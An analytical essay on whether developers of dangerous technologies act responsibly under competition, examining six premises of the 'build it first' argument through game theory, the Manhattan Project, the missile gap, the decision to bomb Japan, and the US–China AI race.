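# Do the developers of a dangerous technology steer it responsibly when they have rivals?

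## The argument that careful people should build it first

People use the responsible-developer argument to defend building a dangerous technology. They reason that someone will build it anyway and that a worse actor is close behind, so careful people should build it first. Physicists used a simpler version in 1939 to interest the United States government in the atomic bomb, and the heads of some AI companies use a fuller one now. Its proponents freely admit the danger and give it as their reason to go ahead.

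These technologies are usually dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and harmful uses. That makes the argument harder to dismiss, because refusing to build them also means giving up their benefits. Fission runs power stations, and an AI system that could help one person design a pathogen could help another cure a disease. Whether the argument holds up depends mostly on what developers do once they have rivals, a question that history and experiments can partly answer.

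### Two statements of it

The older statement is Einstein's *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39* (1939), which Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in the United States, drafted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Einstein told President Franklin Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium would yield vast amounts of power and might also yield bombs, one of which could destroy a whole port. He asked for a trusted go-between, perhaps an unofficial one, to keep the administration in touch with the physicists. He also asked for attention to the supply of uranium ore and money to speed up the experiments. He mentioned Germany only at the end, reporting that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines and that a Berlin institute was repeating some of the American work. He didn't write about what the United States should do with such a bomb or why Americans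 would handle one better than Germans, presumably because he thought Roosevelt didn't need to be told.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues the case at much greater length in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. If Anthropic came to believe safe AI was impossible, he writes, it would stop. He also claims that a company working carefully at the frontier can make the total risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist. *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' behaviour, states the same idea as a conditional: if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier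 than to leave it to others.

The argument that a responsible developer should build the technology first differs from a plain race argument, though people often make the two together. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, sets President Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" beside Amodei's position. Trump's claim requires only a rival and a prize, so a reckless developer could use it as well as a careful one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, similarly distinguish the view that racing is in a country's own interest from the view that a country morally ought to race. People who hold the moral view must also believe that the whole world would be much better off with this winner than with another. The responsible-developer argument is a moral one, so its supporters must believe the same about the developer they favor.

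### The six premises

Written out in full, the argument needs six premises.

1. The technology is coming, whatever this developer does, and a worse actor is close behind.
2. Whoever builds the technology has a say in how people use it.
3. Competing does not cost a careful developer its care.
4. The developer is right to think itself the careful one.
5. Its example raises its rivals' standards by more than its presence speeds them up.
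6. No agreement to hold back is available.

In premise 2 and throughout, a developer is the people or organisation that build a technology, not those who fund, own or use it. A steward is a developer that has a real say over how the technology is used and exercises it to limit harm to others. The competition in premise 3 matters most when it is a race, meaning a contest in which each side gains by being first and can move faster by taking less care. Premise 6 rules out the alternative of restraint, which means choosing not to build, test, deploy or use something one could.

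The six premises are a reconstruction, and few people assert them all. Einstein's letter supports the first but doesn't address the rest. Amodei affirms the second outright, since he holds that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. He is more guarded about the third. He grants that commercial competition drives a "race to the bottom", and Anthropic concedes in its constitution that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. He calls the hope in premise 5 the "race to the top", but admits that a company in the lead also accelerates the field. He doesn't fully hold the sixth premise either. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposes that AI companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian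 ones as far as possible. So he seems to think an agreement to slow down may be possible, though an agreement to stop is not.

If the first premise is false, the careful developer has created the danger it meant to prevent. Einstein came to see his letter that way. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes him as saying that, had he known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have never lifted a finger." If the fourth premise is false, anyone who thinks well of themselves can use the argument, including the worse actor.

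The third and fifth premises are matters of degree. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival working alone has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a careful developer working at its own pace has a 5 per cent chance. Suppose also that the careful developer joins in with an even chance of finishing first, and that only the first to finish matters.

| What competition changes | Careful developer's risk | Rival's risk | Overall risk |
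|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer stays out | – | 20% | 20% |
| Nothing | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| The careful developer hurries | 12% | 20% | 16% |
| The rival hurries | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Both hurry | 12% | 30% | 21% |

In the third and fourth rows, one premise fails but joining in still helps. In the last row both fail, and the world would have been safer if the careful developer had not joined, even though it is still far more careful than its rival. Showing that competition makes developers somewhat less careful therefore doesn't refute the argument, but supporting it takes more than evidence that a company is more careful than its competitors.

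### Meaning well, having control, and things turning out well

People who call a developer responsible may mean that it has good intentions, that it controls how others use its technology, or that the results were good. One of these can easily be true without the others. Suppose a firm breeds a fungus to kill a weed, and a small change to the strain would make it kill wheat.

In the version that goes well, the owners want to harm nobody, keep every culture of the fungus themselves, and supply only farms they inspect, so no wheat dies. People who argue that careful developers should build a dangerous technology first expect those developers to act like these owners.

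The same owners might instead have an army contract under which the cultures belong to the army. When the generals order the wheat-killing strain, the owners sincerely protest, but the generals use it anyway. The owners' intentions are as good as before but make no difference, because they signed away control. Or the army might take the cultures, and a new defence minister might burn them to save on storage. That outcome is fine, but the owners can't take credit for it.

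Well-meaning owners who control the technology can still cause harm through poor judgement. They might keep every culture locked up but misjudge how far the spores travel, and destroy a province's harvest in a field trial.

Finally, some owners might care only about money, but vet every customer because their insurer would otherwise cancel the policy. They would still be stewards, because they limit harm and have the power to do so. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask why drug companies, which also gain by getting to market early, don't keep cutting safety to beat their rivals. They answer that regulation, liability and customers make established industries pay for a larger share of their failures. They thought the same incentives were weaker for AI companies. On that account, much of what looks like conscience in a mature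 industry is a response to law.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Premises 3 and 6 both rely on the prisoner's dilemma, a model from game theory, which is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, tried the game on two colleagues in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about two prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adapt the game to AI to show how advocates of racing see the situation. Higher numbers are better for the side that gets them, and only their order matters.

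| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A should race whatever B does, and B should race for the same reason. They end up with 2 each when they could have had 3 by both holding back. The players don't have to be selfish for this to happen, because the numbers can stand for anything they care about. Two developers who want only the good of humanity could have the same payoffs if each trusts the other less than itself.

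More trust doesn't help the two sides. Askell and colleagues argue that a side should hold back if doing so has the higher expected payoff, given the probability *p* that the other side will hold back too. With these numbers, holding back is worth 3*p*, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 2. Holding back is worth more only if *p* is greater than 2, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. The solution is to change the payoffs, for instance with penalties or with repeated dealings in which each side can later punish the other for cheating.

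Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, is a "trust dilemma". Each side most prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as the racers assume, then rivals have reason to attack before it is finished, losing control of it would threaten the owner too, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions.

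If the 3s and 4s in the table are swapped, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing *p* + 2, so a side should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Inspectors who could give each side that much confidence would be enough to prevent a race. But states act on the payoffs they believe they face. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are well-informed and rational, and a government that thinks loss of control unlikely will still act on the original payoffs and race.

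*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a gloomier case, in which each side gets 2 per round if both are unsafe and only 1 if both are safe. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Both sides would rather both hurry than both take care, so they have nothing to agree on. It becomes a dilemma only when the danger adds up over the whole race, which in this game means that a side that is always unsafe faces a risk of ruin above about 13 per cent.

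Premise 6 therefore amounts to claiming that the rivals are playing a particular one of these games and that nobody can change which one. It also tends to rest on the assumption that holding back is all or nothing. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can agree on a level of investment in safety and still compete over everything else.

### Why the record is hard to read

The argument recommends a policy, and a policy has to work reliably across different developers, technologies and rivals, including when the careful developer is short of money or losing. A single example of a laboratory that stayed careful or cut corners can't settle whether it does. Nor does one developer's failure show that its rival would have done better.

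There are few cases in which to look for a pattern. All five major powers of the Second World War tried to build an atomic bomb, and Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calls this something of a natural experiment, but the attempts were hardly independent. They took place in one war, the British passed their results to the Americans, and the Soviets spied on both. Ord also warns that newer technologies are not weapons, that companies rather than wartime governments may build them, and that even the same process might turn out differently a second time.

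The bomb gets more than its share of attention, partly because historians have studied it so well. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, considers it alongside 1970s gene research and the lie detector, arguing that no single case is a perfect analogy for AI. The lie detector is a useful addition because nobody was racing to build a weapon. Newspapers liked the device and gave it its name, and it spread for decades with little oversight. Technologies that people considered and dropped are much harder to find, because a weapon that nobody built leaves few papers and no ruins. The known cases therefore overrepresent technologies that somebody went ahead with, which makes technology look more inevitable than it was and premise 1 look stronger than it is.

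The worst difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened had the developer acted otherwise. Even for Einstein's letter, this is surprisingly unclear. Roosevelt first responded by setting up a Uranium Committee with $6,000 for research. By Ord's account, the American effort then languished under a badly run committee for three years, until the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had answered a British report on the bomb, and found that the committee's head had filed it away. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the following three years as in the first three. The letter may have helped Oliphant succeed, or he might have succeeded without it.

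In the spring of 1939, before he drafted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, Leo Szilard urged physicists to stop publishing their findings on fission, and some journals eventually held papers back. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed the gap in the American journals, took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to pursue one. The effect of Szilard's campaign is no easier to judge than that of the letter, because nobody can say whether they would have persuaded Moscow any later if the journals had kept publishing.

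## Is the rival really racing?

The responsible-developer argument starts from the claim that the technology is coming anyway and a worse actor is close behind. Developers can seldom check this, because rivals hide their weapons programmes or boast about ones they don't have. At least twice, American scientists helped their government rush to build weapons before a rival that had decided not to race.

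### The German bomb

The physicists who feared a German bomb in 1939 had good reasons, and if there was a race that year, Germany was ahead. Otto Hahn had discovered fission in Berlin the previous December. On 29 April 1939, as Ord recounts, German officials held a secret meeting about it, and the war office began a secret project immediately afterwards. That was three months before Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt. Ord judges that Germany reached a moderate level of political commitment that year and Britain the year after, while the Americans still relied on their badly run committee.

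Three years later the Germans gave up on a bomb. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, their leading physicist, met Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Speer later recalled that the physicists gave him no hope of a bomb for three or four years, which he thought too late to affect the war. He also recalled that Heisenberg couldn't promise that a chain reaction would stop before it consumed the planet. Germany was also short of metals and workers. The government decided against a full bomb programme and left a small group trying to build a reactor. Ord thinks the Germans probably hadn't considered a bomb that used fast neutrons. With slow neutrons, the heat pushes the uranium apart before much of it has reacted, and the bomb fizzles. The Americans had also missed this until the British told them.

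The American effort had barely begun by then. Its spending would still rise a hundredfold, and at its peak, according to Ord, the project employed one in every thousand Americans. The United States therefore spent nearly all of the project's money after Germany had left the race.

The Allies didn't know that. In 1943 they set up Alsos, an intelligence mission of soldiers and scientists who followed the advancing armies in search of German physicists and their papers. In late November 1944 the mission reached Strasbourg, where Heisenberg's colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had been a professor. He had left many of his papers behind. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. The following April the mission found the German reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. It had never sustained a chain reaction, something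 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had managed in December 1942.

The work at Los Alamos, where the Americans were designing the bomb, didn't slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left at the end of 1944 because there was no German bomb to deter, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, whose own nuclear programme had about a hundred researchers and was nowhere near a weapon. Fear of Germany had started the project, but by the time Germany surrendered, the people running it had spent most of the money and were still at war with Japan.

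The Allies' fear that Germany was racing to build an atomic bomb was reasonable in 1939. It was wrong from the middle of 1942, and the Allies took more than two years to find out.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. In October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. A month later a committee of outside experts gave President Eisenhower the Gaither Report, which warned that the Soviets might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground, before they could retaliate. The United States didn't test an ICBM over its full range until November 1958.

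That summer the US Air Force and the CIA forecast that the Soviets would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. American intelligence had made a similar forecast about bombers a few years earlier.

| Soviet weapon | American forecast | What the Soviets had | What the Americans had |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-4 long-range jet bombers, mid-1950s | Hundreds | About 30 in 1956, and 93 ever built | More than 2,500 jet bombers built in all |
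| ICBMs, 1960–61 | Several hundred | 4, at one site | About 40 |

Satellite photographs settled the matter in 1961. In September the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The figure of four comes from Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force.

The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, and it produced the most alarming forecasts. The Army and Navy doubted those forecasts but had less influence. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages", which supported the Air Force's case. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and it remains unclear whether he believed in it.

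The analysts at RAND certainly believed that the Soviet Union was racing. They had clearances to read the secret estimates, and thought they knew about a danger that the public, and even most generals, didn't understand. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there. He and a colleague about his age didn't join RAND's generous pension scheme, because neither expected to live long enough to collect. He later wrote that his clearances had been his undoing, because they let him see the estimates and hardly anyone else who saw them was saying they were wrong.

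The analysts also reasoned from what the Soviets could do to what they would do. The Soviets could build hundreds of missiles, enough to disarm the United States in a surprise attack, and the analysts assumed that a government bent on conquest would build them. When only four turned up, Ellsberg concluded that the analysts had been wrong about Soviet aims as well as Soviet numbers, because a second Hitler would not have passed up his only chance of a disarming first strike. He may have read too much into the small number. The first Soviet ICBM was a poor weapon, huge and slow to fuel, so Khrushchev had practical reasons to wait for a better one. Meanwhile, he was deploying hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could reach Western Europe.

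The Kennedy administration kept building missiles after it learned that the United States, not the Soviet Union, had more of them. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs. The Soviets, who had begun their own large build-up in the middle of the decade, overtook the United States a few years later.

### What two mistaken races can prove

People who worry about a sprint to build advanced AI sometimes draw one lesson from both stories. In each case, they say, able and well-meaning people believed they were racing a totalitarian state that had chosen not to race. The United States wouldn't have sprinted without those people's advocacy and labour, so their main effect was to bring the weapons forward, perhaps by a decade for the bomb and five years for a large missile force. If the bomb had come in the mid-1950s, it would have come in peacetime and after Stalin's death, when governments might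 have been readier to put it under international control. They conclude that AI researchers could make the same mistake about China, and that nobody should call for a sprint without strong evidence that the other side is sprinting.

The dates in this argument are guesses, and the decade seems too long, because British physicists had already worked out that a bomb was feasible and the Soviet Union had revived its small programme in 1943. But the basic point about wasted haste holds up well, especially for the missiles.

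The obvious objection is that the two cases were picked because they fit. They show that a country can rush because it wrongly believes it is in a race, but not how often this happens. Finding that out would require a list of every time a country thought it was in a technological race, including the times it was right. Nobody seems to have compiled one, but it isn't hard to find cases where the country was right.

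The most important example of a rival that really was racing is the Soviet atomic bomb. After the war, American officials commonly expected the Soviets to need about a decade to build one, but they tested one in August 1949, after four years. *Deception & Misdirection*, an essay from the Capital Research Center, a conservative American research group, cites Germany in the 1930s against the idea that arms races come from misunderstanding. In 1932 the British Foreign Secretary told a disarmament conference that the world no longer believed in securing peace by preparing for war. Hitler took office the next year and talked about peace while he rearmed. The Soviet Union also secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons.

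Even the Soviet Union raced to build missiles only some of the time. Wohlstetter (1974) called the standard theories of the arms race "blunt instruments" and asked for an appraisal of the competition that had actually happened, rather than a legendary one. Albert Wohlstetter was one of the RAND analysts who had warned of a Soviet first strike in the 1950s, so he had a reputation to defend. Still, the numbers for the 1960s supported him. American forecasts of Soviet missile forces were mostly too low in that decade, when the Soviets were building fast. Earlier forecasts had been too high because the Soviets were hardly building at the time.

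Other cases are mixed. In 1909 the British government feared that Germany was secretly speeding up construction of its dreadnoughts, a new type of battleship. Germany was building them, but it finished them no sooner than it had announced. In Iraq, inspectors found a nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 war that Western intelligence had largely missed. The armies that invaded in 2003 found none of the weapons stockpiles they were looking for.

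In all these cases, officials acted with great confidence on bad estimates of their rivals, which were sometimes off by a factor of a hundred. But the rival wasn't always imaginary. A developer who says that a worse actor is close behind might be right, though agreement among well-informed people isn't much evidence of it.

The Soviet Union was a dangerous rival in a real race for the bomb, but the American effort to build one quickly also sped up the Soviet programme. Thanks to Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of an American one. Ord adds that, according to Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet programme, uranium captured in Germany brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year.

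### How two frightened sides can end up racing

A rival may also start racing because it thinks you are. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950 and Robert Jervis later did most to develop. One state buys weapons because it is afraid. Its neighbour can't tell that the motive is fear, so it prepares for an attack. The first state, knowing that it meant no harm, takes those preparations as proof of hostility and buys more weapons, so both states spend a great deal and end up less safe.

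Jervis argued that the problem is worst when offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending. Early ICBMs met both conditions. A government might want them only to deter an attack, but missiles that can strike an enemy's airfields in retaliation can also strike them first. A country that fortifies its border frightens its neighbours much less.

Jervis didn't think all hostility worked this way. He complained that people who explained the Cold War by mutual fear had assumed the Soviet Union was content with what it had, while offering little evidence. Threats make things worse if a rival is arming out of fear, but concessions make things worse if it is arming to expand. The two motives can also be hard to separate. Japan's leaders tried to dominate Asia in the 1930s partly because they thought their country would never be safe while it depended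 on others for raw materials.

The psychologist Scott Plous tried to find out which situation the superpowers were in by asking about each side's preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side most wants to arm while the other disarms. Plous proposed that the superpowers were instead in a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side likes mutual disarmament best and dreads disarming alone, but believes that the other would most like to be the only one armed. With payoffs like those in the earlier tables, side A's misunderstanding looks like this, and side B's is the mirror image.

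| Outcome | What it is worth to A | What B thinks it is worth to A |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Only A races | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 |

B concludes from the right-hand column that A would race whatever B did, so B races too, to get 2 instead of 0. A reasons the same way about B. They both race and get 2 each, when each could have had the outcome it liked best, and each takes the other's racing as confirmation that the other was always going to race. It would be enough here for each side to learn what the other wants, whereas in a real prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs.

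In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed United States senators and a group of stand-ins for Soviet political elites, and reviewed public declarations by both governments. He found that the two sides perceived the payoffs differently, and that neither side's perception matched the real payoffs.

Politicians may flatter their own country. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, partly addressed this problem by asking members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what American and Soviet leaders wanted. He again concluded that the perceptual dilemma fitted better, though by then he accepted that the superpowers' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War. But when other researchers questioned Australian parliamentarians, businesspeople, soldiers and peace campaigners, more of them saw a prisoner's dilemma,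 often because they thought both superpowers were aggressive.

None of these respondents were Soviet leaders, and a leader who planned to cheat would also claim to want mutual disarmament. The surveys make it plausible that part of the arms race was a misunderstanding, but we can't tell from them how large a part.

In a second paper, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) tested two strategies for dealing with this problem. One copied the other player's moves from the start, and the other began with some unconditional cooperation before copying. Starting with cooperation drew more cooperation in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, as one would expect if the players were racing only because they misread each other. Plous later recommended a clear, time-limited series of disarmament steps, so that a side that had misjudged its rival could stop before giving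 away much.

### The United States and China

Many American officials and executives say that the United States is in an AI race with China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at nearly every mental task. The original Manhattan Project was meant to beat Germany to the atomic bomb, but Germany dropped out of that race.

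The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. We can't infer much from this small gap about whether China is racing, because following is easier than leading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a company can train its model on a competitor's outputs, and that a state can steal a model. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where five means keeping out a well-resourced state that is making a serious effort. A country could therefore stay a few months behind without a crash programme. If it does so by copying, it will also speed up whenever the leader does, as the Soviets did in the 1940s.

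AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missile arsenals. A satellite could photograph launch sites at Plesetsk, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that measurements of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. They worry that each side will form its own view of who is ahead, and that both may expect to win a war.

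Rendall and his co-authors find no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They don't see the secrecy and tight control of technology that went with the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from it as the Air Force gained from the missile gap. Even the American government doesn't always act as if it believed the story, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

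Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had earlier listed other signs that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were publishing the weights of many leading models, which let anyone run them. The last sign seems the most telling, because a government that expected superintelligence to decide who ruled the world would be unlikely to let its companies give away their best models.

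This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two papers share two authors and both rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh, so they don't independently confirm each other. They also depend on public behaviour, and both the German and the American atomic projects were secret. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 news report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Nobody seems to have shown that China is racing for superintelligence, but a secret project could exist without outsiders knowing.

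The answer also depends on what counts as racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country races to AGI when its decisions about advanced AI are driven mainly by the aim of getting there before others. By that standard, China could compete fiercely for customers and military applications without racing. But an American AI company also has American rivals, and they are certainly building advanced AI, so the first half of premise 1 is fairly safe to assume for a company. Rendall and colleagues also mention a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The company then needs to show that its competitors are worse than it is, which is more awkward to say about another American firm than about a foreign dictatorship.

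Governments could improve on this guesswork by watching for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, tracking large shipments of chips, looking for the data centres that use them, and following state spending. None of this would directly reveal a rival's intentions, but a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be hard to hide from all of these checks.

### Whether racing makes the opponent race

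Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly argue that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too. Racing gives the opponent reason to fear domination and to conclude that mutual restraint is hopeless. The racing country also gives up other ways to influence its opponent, such as offering an agreement that both sides can verify or threatening to sabotage a dangerous project.

They build this into the prisoner's dilemma by changing two of the payoffs. If both sides race, each gets 1 instead of 2, because haste makes disaster more likely. One reason is that doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. A side that races alone gets 3 instead of 4, because a small lead may not let it dominate anyone. If both sides hold back, each still gets 3, and a side that holds back alone still gets 0.

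They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the one that is better whatever the opponent does. That's correct, but on these numbers racing is never worse than holding back. If the opponent holds back, a side gets 3 either way. If the opponent races, the side gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A government that treated its opponent's choice as fixed would still race.

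The case for holding back therefore depends on how much our choice influences the opponent's. Suppose the opponent holds back with probability *q* if we do, and with probability *r* if we race. Holding back is worth 3*q*, and racing is worth 3*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + 2*r*. If our choice makes no difference, *q* equals *r*, and racing is better unless the opponent is certain to hold back. If our racing makes the opponent certain to race, *r* is 0, and holding back is better when *q* is more than one in three. If the opponent has a 20 per cent chance of holding back even when we race, *q* must be more than about 47 per cent. These thresholds, like the payoffs, are illustrative.

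Nobody knows *q* or *r* for China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support their claim with plausible reasoning about incentives, not measurements. They also decline to say whether a country should race against an opponent that will race no matter what. Even then, racing could be a mistake if two reckless projects are more likely than one to cause human extinction and extinction is worse than losing.

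### The best case for racing

The strongest advocates of racing have an argument that doesn't depend on China already racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could use some of the extra months to work on safety at the most dangerous moment. Without a lead, he argued, a country would have to choose between safety and losing. He thought a strong lead would also allow Washington to set up an international safety regime.

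Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they fairly set out several other considerations that help Aschenbrenner's case. Advanced AI could cure diseases and make people much richer, and delay would postpone those benefits. Safety researchers may need powerful systems both to study and to help with their work. And if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, a lead of a few months could become enormous. A government that waited for proof that China was racing might then get it too late. The United States survived the expensive mistakes of 1942 and 1958, but Aschenbrenner would say that it might not survive underestimating a rival.

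Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan requires China to do nothing while the United States gains the power to disarm it. Like Katzke and Futerman, they fear that a rival might attack first and that the winner's own institutions might not survive the victory. They add that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be safe.

The last point shows a weakness in the case for racing. A lead makes AI safer only if the country that holds it slows down and uses the extra time to work on safety, and a government uninterested in safety has no reason to do that. Even a government that wanted to slow down might already have lost its lead if a rival could catch up by stealing its newest model.

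## Who decides how it is used?

The people who build a dangerous technology often don't control it afterwards, even if they win the race to build it. Premise 2 of the responsible-developer argument is that whoever builds the technology has a say in how people use it. The scientists who built the atomic bomb had very little say, although some of them had started the project. AI companies begin in a stronger position because they usually keep running the systems they sell. The United States government tested that position in 2026.

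### The decision to use the atomic bomb

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project for the US Army, which owned everything its laboratories produced. In the spring of 1945 he set up a committee of officers and scientists to choose Japanese cities as targets, and in May it met in Robert Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, struck Kyoto off the list, and Groves tried repeatedly to put it back.

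Stimson also formed the Interim Committee, a group of officials and science administrators who advised him on atomic policy. On 1 June they recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. A panel of four physicists advised the committee: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. Lawrence later recalled that they had discussed a harmless demonstration with the committee over lunch for perhaps ten minutes.

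Harry Truman had been president for less than two weeks when Stimson and Groves briefed him on the bomb on 25 April. Groves later described Truman's decision as "one of noninterference" with existing plans. Groves drafted the order of 25 July for the air force to drop the first bomb after about 3 August and further bombs as soon as they were ready. The Army therefore did not need a separate decision from the president to bomb Nagasaki. Truman took firm control only the next day, 10 August, when he forbade dropping a third bomb without his express authority.

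Several scientists gave advice along the way, but none of them had the power to stop the bombing.

### What the Chicago scientists tried

Most of the organised dissent came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which Compton directed. Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) write in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* that the laboratory had finished its main tasks by 1945, and some of its scientists began to think about what nuclear weapons would mean after the war. With those tasks finished, the Army also had less reason to keep the scientists happy.

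In early June a committee under James Franck, a refugee from Germany and a Nobel laureate, wrote what became known as the Franck Report. The committee doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight, since ordinary bombing would already have burned most of its large cities. They worried more about the Soviet Union. They argued that a country that secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning would find it very hard to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. They didn't rule out bombing Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

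Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June, and Stimson asked the scientific panel for its opinion. On 16 June Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. So the physicists with the best access to the government contradicted the advice of Franck's committee.

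The idea of demonstrating the atomic bomb before using it on a city may have been dismissed too quickly. Von Hippel and Yoshida accept that a night-time explosion over Tokyo Bay would have faded within seconds and left nothing to inspect. But a bomb dropped on forested mountains within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have felled and burned trees over an area 3 kilometres across. They think this could have impressed Japan's leaders as much as the destruction of two distant cities, though they admit that nobody will ever know.

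The panel also recommended that the United States tell Britain, Russia, France and China that it had made progress on the weapon and might use it, and invite their ideas for cooperation. This recommendation had little effect. At Potsdam in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

That month, at Compton's suggestion, Farrington Daniels polled the Chicago scientists. Voters chose one of five options and put its number in an envelope. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff polled.

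| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in making Japan surrender promptly at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
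| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and don't use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", is hard to interpret. It might mean exploding a bomb over empty land, destroying a naval base, or destroying one city and then pausing. Someone who took it to mean the last of these could say that Hiroshima was the demonstration, although Japan had only three days to respond before the bombing of Nagasaki.

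According to Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition*, somebody manipulated the figures to suggest that 87 per cent of the scientists favoured some sort of military use. That figure is the total for the first three options, and it isn't exactly false, because those who chose options 2 and 3 accepted full use if Japan still refused to surrender. But 85 per cent of the voters chose something other than option 1, which was closest to what the Army was about to do.

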